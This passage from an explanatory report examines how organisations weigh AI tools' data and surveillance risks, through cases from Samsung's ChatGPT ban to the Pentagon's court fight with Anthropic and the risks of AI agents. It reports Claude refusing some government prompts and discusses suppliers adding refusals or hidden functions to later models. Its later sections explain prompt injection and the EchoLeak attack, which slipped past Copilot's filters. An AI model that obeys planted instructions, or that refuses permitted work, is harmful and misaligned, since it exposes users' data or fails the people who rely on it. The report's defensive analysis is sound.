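| The provider keeps the data | Deletion within about 30 days, or no storage | Court orders, and providers that change their terms |
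| The data goes to a place nobody has approved | Hosting in an approved cloud, or an in-house portal | Faults in the approved service |
| Staff paste in things they shouldn't | Security training before access | Staff still make mistakes |

The first of these changes was partly in place before Samsung's leaks. CIO Dive pointed out that, unless companies opted in, OpenAI did not train on text they sent through its API, the interface that lets a customer's own software call the model. It normally kept that text for 30 days. With some engineering work, Samsung could therefore have built a simple internal chat page that used the same model in the spring of 2023. OpenAI now promises all its business customers that it won't train on their data by default, and an outside audit covers its security controls. A contract is better evidence than the Furby manufacturer's denials, because a customer can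 sue if a term is broken.

In 2024, more than a year after restricting ChatGPT, JPMorgan gave over 60,000 employees LLM Suite, a portal that passes their requests to OpenAI's model under the bank's own terms. NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant* quotes Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, on the reason for both the restriction and the portal: "we don't want it being used to train the model." By mid-May 2025 about 200,000 people were using the portal, according to American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*. The bank can also change the model behind the portal without staff having to learn a new tool.

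Samsung took three years to open access to outside chatbots. In April and May 2026 it tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees of the division that makes phones and appliances, and decided to give access only to people who had completed security training, Digital Today reported. That division opened access on 12 June. The chip division, which had leaked in 2023, still had no date the day before, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced a deployment to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea. Samsung is keeping Gauss, the in-house AI it had offered staff in the meantime.

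### Why retention is still in dispute

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. The order covered free and paid consumer accounts, the Team plan for smaller businesses, and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, and API customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose text OpenAI never stores. The general duty to keep data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still holds some data from April to September of that year.

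A provider can also change its terms. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Microsoft, which sells its own assistant, responded by limiting its employees' use of the model, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cited The Verge.

Anthropic required data logs because an attacker can split an operation into requests that each look harmless, and a provider that discards every request immediately will never see the pattern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and thought it could hurt its business. OpenAI answered with a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the content, or keeps the only keys to it. OpenAI's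 staff learn the type and severity of a problem but do not see the text, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Anthropic then made a similar change after talks with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries. It announced that customers could hold the logs in their own cloud accounts and review the alerts themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In both designs the model still has to read each request on a server the customer does not control, so the customer still has to trust the provider to some extent. The customer also has to protect the logs, which anyone who steals the right password can read.

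### The House of Representatives and the Pentagon

The US House of Representatives judged AI assistants by which cloud services would receive its data. In June 2023 it banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed staff limited use of the paid one. In March 2024 its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, declared Microsoft's Copilot "unauthorized for House use" and had it removed from all House Windows devices. Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024) reported that the House's Office of Cybersecurity had found a "threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services".

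Microsoft was building Copilot into Windows, so the assistant could arrive on an office computer without anyone there asking for it, which made a quick block sensible. The block covered the commercial version, and Szpindor's office said it would vet Microsoft's government version before letting staff use it, according to SlashGear's *Here's Why Congress Banned Microsoft's Copilot AI*. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would adopt Copilot, beginning with a trial of up to 6,000 licences and stronger data protections than the ordinary product has. The House saw the same risk as it had 18 months earlier, when it blocked a version that sent data to an unapproved place, but the version it was now adopting did not do that.

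The armed forces followed a similar course on a larger scale. In September 2023 the Space Force paused the use of web-based AI tools, partly because of what an adversary could learn by combining many users' requests. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial models on terms the department has approved. It began with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's cloud standard for sensitive but unclassified information, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived at the end of August, according to Fortune (2026).

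The Pentagon's AI platform grew from 80,000 users in December to 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and to 1.7 million by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, blamed the low starting figure on confusion about where to find the tool and what it was for. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* quotes him as saying that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that". The remark is a little alarming because his department depends on rules, but giving 3 million people clear permission to use a vetted service is safer than leaving them to guess what is allowed.

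Approval at Impact Level 5 does not stop someone from typing a classified fact into an unclassified service. The service's scale also brings back the problem of the Strava map. If each of the 1.7 million users asked one question a week, the service would handle about 88 million a year, and anyone who stole them could see which units were suddenly asking about Arctic clothing or a particular port. The department reduced the risk that worried the Space Force by choosing the hosts, but added to it by gathering the questions in one place.

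### Whether staff obey a ban

Surveys suggest that many people use AI tools at work regardless of the rules. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking company policy when using it, such as by uploading sensitive information to free public tools, and more than half hid their use. People tend to under-report breaking rules, so the real share may be higher. The figures do not separate employers that ban AI from those that permit it with conditions.

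Network records are better evidence on that point. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking web services, reported in its *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026) that about nine in ten of its customers blocked at least one AI app. Even so, 47 per cent of the people using AI at those companies did so through personal accounts, down from 78 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share with an account managed by their employer rose from 25 to 62 per cent. The most natural explanation is that approved accounts drew people away from personal ones, though the figures do not prove it. Blocking alone had left most users on personal accounts. Netskope cannot see what employees do on their own phones over a mobile connection, so its figures for personal accounts are probably too low.

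IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that a fifth of the 600 breached organisations it studied had suffered an incident involving unapproved AI tools. IBM sells security services too, so it has some interest in the result.

In the break-even test, disobedience lowers r, the share of the risk that a ban removes, while C rises as the tools improve. The next table applies the test to a firm where 4,000 people would use a chatbot if it were allowed. All the figures are invented. A serious leak would cost $100 million. Each user's yearly chance of causing one is 1 in 100,000 with a personal account and 1 in a million with an approved one. Under a ban, 1,600 people secretly keep using personal accounts. If the firm provides an approved tool, at $240 a year per person, 400 do. An employee's time is worth $50 an hour, and there are 220 working days in a year.

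| Invented yearly costs | No rule | Ban, when the tool saves 2 minutes a day | Ban, when it saves 10 minutes a day | Approved tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected leaks | $4.0 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $0.76 million |
| Lost working time | none | $0.88 million | $4.4 million | none |
| Licences | none | none | none | $0.86 million |
| Total | $4.0 million | $2.5 million | $6.0 million | $1.6 million |

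If the tool saves each person two minutes a day, as may have been the case in early 2023, a ban costs less than having no rule. If it saves ten minutes, the ban costs more than the leaks it prevents. An approved tool costs the least in both cases, so a firm that could buy one had little reason to keep its ban. On these figures, the first bans were sound, but many lasted too long. Samsung's is the clearest example, although Gauss must have reduced the time its staff lost.

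The result depends on the value of the secrets. If a serious leak would cost $10 million instead, having no rule would cost $400,000 a year and the approved tool about $940,000, so a firm with less valuable secrets could reasonably choose to have no rule.

### Recall, which sends nothing

All these decisions depended on what happens to data after it leaves the building. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new class of laptops with AI chips, and designed it to avoid this question. Whenever the screen changed, Windows would save a picture of it, as often as every five seconds. Software on the laptop would read and index the text in each picture so that the user could later search for a half-remembered web page or message. On a laptop with 256 gigabytes of storage, Microsoft set aside 25 gigabytes for the pictures, enough for about three months. Because none of this went to Microsoft,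 Recall would have passed the test that had kept Copilot out of the House.

Security researchers looked at the laptop instead. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, examined Recall before its release and found that it kept its index in an ordinary database in the user's own folder, in plain text whenever the user was signed in. Windows encrypted the disk, which protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but a malicious program running under the user's account could read the index as easily as the user could. Within days another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that automatically collected Recall's screenshots and text. Microsoft had warned that Recall would not hide passwords or account numbers that appeared on the screen, and it had planned to turn the feature on by default.

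Microsoft changed course quickly. On 7 June 2024 it made Recall optional and promised to encrypt the index. A week later it withdrew the feature from the launch, which was due on 18 June. David Weston, a Microsoft vice-president for security, described the new design in September in *Update on Recall Security and Privacy Architecture* (2024):

- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and the user can remove it altogether.
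- Windows encrypts the pictures and the index, with keys that the laptop's security chip protects and ties to the user's sign-in.
- The user has to sign in again, normally by face or fingerprint, before searching.
- Decryption happens in an isolated part of the computer's memory that other programs cannot read.
- A filter tries to leave out passwords, card numbers and identity numbers.

Microsoft released this version to the public in April 2025. Beaumont tested it that month and credited the company with a serious effort, but he found that after the first set-up, Recall accepted a short PIN in place of a face or fingerprint. Anyone who knew or guessed the PIN could search months of somebody's work. He also found the filter unreliable. The Register, a technology news site, found the same in an August 2025 test, in which Recall saved some card numbers and passwords but not others.

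The encryption has held up better than the filter. In April 2026 Hagenah published a new version of his tool that did not attack the encrypted store. It waited until the user had signed in to Recall, then took the decrypted pictures and text from the less protected program that displays them. Microsoft replied that this crossed no security boundary, since Windows generally lets a program see what the user who runs it can see. Microsoft is right about how Windows works, which means the redesign makes theft slower and harder but does not prevent it. Malware can no longer silently copy the whole store, and has to be running when the user opens Recall.

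### On-device processing as a criterion

When data is processed on the device, the provider cannot obtain it. Nobody at Microsoft can read the pictures, a court cannot order the company to hand them over, and a break-in at its data centres would not expose them. These are large gains, and the banks and the House had been looking for them. In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on its members' work devices because its technicians could not establish how much data the features sent out. Features that demonstrably worked on the device would have met that objection.

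The criterion covers only the sending step of the path from sensor to adversary, but Recall made the keeping step much worse. Suppose malware infects 5 of a company's 1,000 laptops each year, and the security team removes it after a day. Without Recall, a thief sees five days' worth of screens in a year. If the laptops have Recall and all five users open it that day, the thief could get three months of screens from each laptop, or about 450 days' worth in total. Those screenshots may include documents the user has since deleted and web pages the company never meant anyone to store on a laptop.

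Recall's screenshots can also include other people's words. Signal, a messaging app whose users can set messages to disappear, found in 2025 that Recall would capture the messages before they disappeared. Microsoft had given app makers no dedicated way to block this, so Signal marked its window as copyright-protected video, which Windows leaves out of screenshots.

A wake-word detector and Recall both process data on the device, but the detector overwrites its few seconds of sound, while Recall builds an archive. An assessor therefore has to ask how much data a local tool keeps, for how long, and what an intruder would need to read it. A local translator that stores nothing can be a better choice than a cloud assistant for confidential work. Recall is harder to justify on a laptop that handles secrets, because its only benefit is easier searching, and Windows can already search files and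 email without taking screenshots. Microsoft seems to agree for large organisations, since it leaves Recall off on the computers they manage unless an administrator makes it available.

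## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, an American supplier, a supply chain risk, mainly because officials feared the company would stop its AI model, Claude, from doing what the military wanted. Eavesdropping played almost no part in their reasons, whereas security teams that restricted ChatGPT and Copilot worried about what a supplier might learn from their data.

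### The dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

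In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

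On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

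The Pentagon gave its formal reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He argued that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, took the dispute to the press and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

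### What the law counts as a supply chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
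| What it protects | The department's national security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, a broader category |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling in 2026 | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the appeals court in Washington, while challenges under section 3252 start in a district court. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) described the two designations as separate and made under different legal authority.

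The word "adversary" suggests an enemy, and the department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The phrase "any person" can include an American company with no ill will. The verbs "subvert" and "manipulate" also differ, because subverting a system normally means undermining it, while a company can manipulate the design of its own product openly and for reasons it considers good.

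The case under the 2018 Act depends largely on how broadly courts read "manipulate." The word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general word in such a list as covering only similar acts. On that reading, an openly declared restriction would not count as manipulation. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to other threats.

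Judges had little precedent to go on. A Lawfare analysis found only one publicly reported earlier use of either power, in September 2025. The label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Her 59-page order deals at length with how the military's version of Claude works, because Michael's main fear depended on it.

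Once Anthropic gives a finished model to the department or its contractor, Anthropic cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not learn or drift while in use. To change it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone installs it. The usage restrictions exist only in the contract, and Anthropic cannot enforce them by technical means.

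The government did not dispute any of this. By late March, Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and government lawyers argued instead that it might "poison" a later version of Claude. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the only remaining difference was that officials did not trust Anthropic.

Lin held that distrust alone did not justify the designation. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. She saw no reason to expect sabotage from a company that argued in public and offered to help the department switch to another supplier. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, but the company took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

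She also found that the department had skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. The statute requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. In his letters, Hegseth stated the conclusion without discussing any alternative. Under the department's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, the negotiator.

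Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising the government, which violated the First Amendment. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin also found that the department had violated due process, since Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote control if asked. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with the company.

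The judge cancelled the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) but left the department free to choose another supplier. The government won on the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and on claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

### The Washington ruling

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

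In the final opinion of 25 September, written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, the court held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

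*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority based that fear on Anthropic's conduct as well as its terms. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The department therefore had some evidence that a restriction could affect real work, and did not have to wait for a failure in combat before acting.

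On free speech, Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department saw as essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. They also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. In their view, it was up to the President and the Secretary of War to balance the risks.

At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to every supplier's model, so opacity alone cannot explain why the department excluded Anthropic's. The majority's stronger point is that Anthropic had already limited what Claude would do and had refused to drop two limits in its contract.

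Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the definition in the 2018 Act did not cover Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but that must be a mistake, because this was the majority's position. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reported that she had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

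### Can both rulings be right?

The two rulings can be reconciled on the statutes, since a company that is neither an adversary nor a saboteur may still be a person who might manipulate a product. They are harder to reconcile on the facts and the Constitution, because the two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix this and that nobody at the agency seemed to suspect malice. These refusals were probably among those that counted against Anthropic in Washington. They are fair evidence that Claude's built-in limits can get in the way of government work, but weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly add more.

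On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth denied it the advance notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

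Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the petition by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work under the 2018 Act, although the designation under section 3252 is void.

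### What agencies did in the meantime

Officials went on using Anthropic's products while calling the company a threat. Hegseth's order gave the department up to six months to replace Claude. That is a long time to keep using a suspected saboteur's software, though abrupt withdrawal could also have endangered operations.

Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work on 7 April and briefed senior officials on it. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House. Judge Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a risk, and the appeals court had just left one of the two designations in force. In June parts of the NSA lost access to a version called Mythos 5 after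 the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

Lin treated this conduct as inconsistent with any genuine fear of sabotage. It is good evidence against such a fear, but not quite as strong as she suggests. Under the break-even test, an agency can believe in a risk and still accept it if going without the tool would do more harm. A model that finds weaknesses in software could be very useful to the NSA. The agency's choice shows that its officials thought the benefit outweighed the risk in that use, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's description of an "unacceptable national security threat".

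Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act supports the same conclusion. If he had carried it out, the military would have depended on a supplier it was forcing to work, and Anthropic would surely have had more reason to resist than under an ordinary contract.

### Control after approval

The dispute suggests that assessors could ask any AI supplier whether it can change, limit or withdraw its product after approval. For Claude in military systems, the answer is not the same for all three.

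| What the supplier might do | Could Anthropic do it? | What the department could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the installed model | No | Keep the tested copy |
| Change the next version | Yes, when training it | Test the new version, or decline to install it |
| Limit what users may do | Yes, in the contract and through training | Negotiate, test for refusals, or use another supplier |
| Withdraw the product | Not an installed copy, but it could stop supplying new versions | Keep a second supplier ready |

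By this measure, Anthropic had less control over Claude than a carmaker has over a car that receives remote updates or DeepSeek has over its own app.

The argument for treating such control as a security threat is that a military unit that plans around an AI model depends on it to work in situations nobody has tested. If the supplier has trained the new version to refuse a lawful task, the unit suffers the same harm whether the supplier acted from conscience or treachery. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a model can do worse on one subject than on the rest, as DeepSeek's R1 did when a request mentioned Tibet. The department also cannot verify what the supplier intends. Lawfare found the designation legally flawed but accepted that Claude poses some worrying reliability issues from the government's point of view.

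The main objection is that the whole industry has this control, so it cannot justify excluding only one supplier. Any company that trains AI models can put a hidden function or a new refusal into its next model, and, as Lin pointed out, many ordinary software suppliers could do much the same through updates.

Anthropic's refusal is also evidence against secret sabotage, because a company that planned to poison its model would do better to sign the contract and say nothing. The refusal put a $200 million agreement at risk, and Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, which makes its stated limits more credible.

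Punishing a supplier for stating its limits also gives others a reason to hide theirs, which deprives assessors of some of the best information available. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the Washington ruling for making contractors' position more uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its view is unsurprising, but suppliers do have this incentive to hide their limits.

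A supplier's control over its product after approval is a sound reason to prefer another product or to insist on keeping a tested copy, but it does not show that the supplier is an enemy. If the department needed a model for uses that Anthropic would not allow, the obvious remedy was to buy a different one.

### How far the response should have gone

The government could have stopped at several points, and each further step should be judged by what it adds. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that hidden sabotage of Claude in military systems would cause $10 billion in harm.

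| Invented figures | Extra yearly cost | Extra share of risk removed | Break-even chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every new version before installing it | $5 million | 0.6 | 1 in 1,200 a year |
| Remove Claude from the department's own systems | $100 million | 0.3 | 1 in 30 a year |
| Exclude it from contractors' defence work too | $100 million | 0.08 | 1 in 8 a year |
| Bar contractors from all business with Anthropic | $1 billion | 0.01 | None: it costs more than it could save |

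Testing is easily worth its cost, and the department was already doing it. Removing Claude is harder to justify on the fear of sabotage alone, because it breaks even only if the chance of sabotage is 1 in 30, which is high for a company with a Top Secret clearance. That threshold depends on how well testing works. If testing eliminated only a tenth of the risk and removing Claude eliminated another 80 per cent, removal would break even at 1 in 80. Removal would also be easier to justify if another supplier's model were just as good, as Hegseth implied, because switching would cost less.

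*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers in the California case said the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. If the threat was a poisoned model, the code it wrote would be an obvious way for the harm to reach the system. The department could still forbid this use separately.

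Hegseth's ban on all business between contractors and Anthropic was an overreaction even if the department's assumptions were correct. A contractor that uses Claude to answer questions from airline customers gives Anthropic no way into a weapons system. The order to every federal agency to stop using Claude was nearly as hard to defend, because it included agencies that have no part in national security.

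Replacing Claude does not remove the underlying problem either, because a new supplier that has agreed to "all lawful uses" can still train a later version that refuses some of them, on purpose or by accident. The department's best protection is to hold its own copy of the model and decide when to install a new version, as it already did with Claude.

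## AI agents on sensitive networks

Holding a tested copy of a model limits what a supplier can do to it later. It does much less to limit what the model does once an institution makes it an agent, with an account, permissions and a job. The rules described so far fit agents badly because officials wrote them for things that people carry to a door, drive to a gate or type into.

### Where the device criteria fall short

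Most device rules block one step on the path from sensor to adversary, but an email agent needs nearly all of those steps because it has to read messages, process them on a server, keep some of what it has read and perhaps send a reply. Its access is authorised, so checks for unauthorised access will not flag it.

The worst a faulty hearing aid can do is leak a conversation, but a faulty agent can also delete records, change a contract or pay an invoice. The harm therefore depends more on the agent's permissions than on what the product is.

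An AI agent can respond to the same request with different actions on different days, partly because language models choose their words with some randomness and partly because the text surrounding the request differs. Testing can therefore estimate how often an agent makes a mistake, but cannot show that it never will. An agent that mishandles one task in 1,000 will get through a test of 100 tasks without a mistake about nine times in ten. If 2,000 employees each give it five tasks a day, it will mishandle about ten a day.

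Outsiders can steer an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it to make the system follow an attacker's instructions. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. If an agent is asked to summarise a letter that tells the reader to copy confidential files and send them to a stranger, it may treat that instruction as part of its task, although most human clerks would not follow it.

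More people can try to misuse an AI email agent than a phone. A spy has to reach the phone, its connection or the maker's servers to misuse a phone, but needs only an employee's email address to try to misuse an email agent.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security showed that an outsider could use an email to extract internal information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw. The outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it read that email along with internal documents. Following the planted instructions, Copilot wrote internal information into its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send that information to an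 outside server. The employee did not have to click anything and saw nothing unusual.

Microsoft's protections included a filter for planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of sites the program could load content from. The researchers got past all of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

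Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence of what an outsider could have done, but it does not show that anyone lost data.

A check on where Copilot stored and processed data, the test the House of Representatives had used a year earlier, would have missed the EchoLeak flaw. Internal files went only to servers that customers had already accepted, until Copilot's answer carried their contents out. Capturing network traffic can also miss a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in a ChatGPT research agent that users could connect to a Gmail inbox. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so a company recording all traffic on its own network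 might have seen no sign of the leak.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from trusted text, for instance by wrapping outside text in labels and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them. Nothing enforces this rule, so the labels help only as far as the model follows it. Keeping outside email away from internal documents altogether gives stronger protection, but they concede that the assistant may then miss relevant information.

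### OpenClaw

In 2026, several companies restricted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging accounts. Chinese authorities responsible for government offices and state-owned firms also restricted it, so the maker's nationality probably mattered less than it had with DeepSeek.

The case also shows that on-device processing is a limited criterion for judging surveillance risk. DeepSeek's downloaded model could not contact anyone by itself, but an agent on the same computer can, because someone has given it accounts and tools for that purpose. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, but they cannot tell from it what the agent will do with a cleverly worded message.

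When an employee installs an AI agent, it works with the employee's permissions. The security team may have no list of the agent's tools, no separate account to suspend and no record that distinguishes the agent's actions from the employee's. Blocking these agents was a sensible first response, as blocking ChatGPT was in early 2023, but it will likewise make less sense as the tools become more useful.

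### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Attackers can also reach an agent by taking over one of its legitimate users. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

- In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
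- In September they invited another engineer to interviews for a job at a company that did not exist, then sent a coding test containing malware.
- On 20 October they used that engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets.
- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to make the wallet service release the money. They emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

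One of the two developers' devices held a digital key that could be used to install software on company systems, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group. North Korea denies it.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes a cyber expert who describes the company's AI tools as part of the hack, which exposed failures in workplace AI security. It is unclear exactly what the tools did for the attackers. They may have worked as designed, serving whoever was using an engineer's computer. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and says it will invite outside experts to review the incident. The review could establish whether the tools had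 access to more than the engineer did, the most important question for vetting.

### What six cyber agencies advised in May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published five months before the theft, describes a similar fictional case. The NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it jointly with cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

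In one example, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all the agent's access, including the ability to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs record the attacker's actions under the agent's trusted identity, so nobody notices for some time. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with less access tricks into misusing its privileges.

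The agencies sort the dangers into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | The purchasing agent |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for instance because old permissions stay valid | An attacker gets from a scheduling component to billing and refunds |
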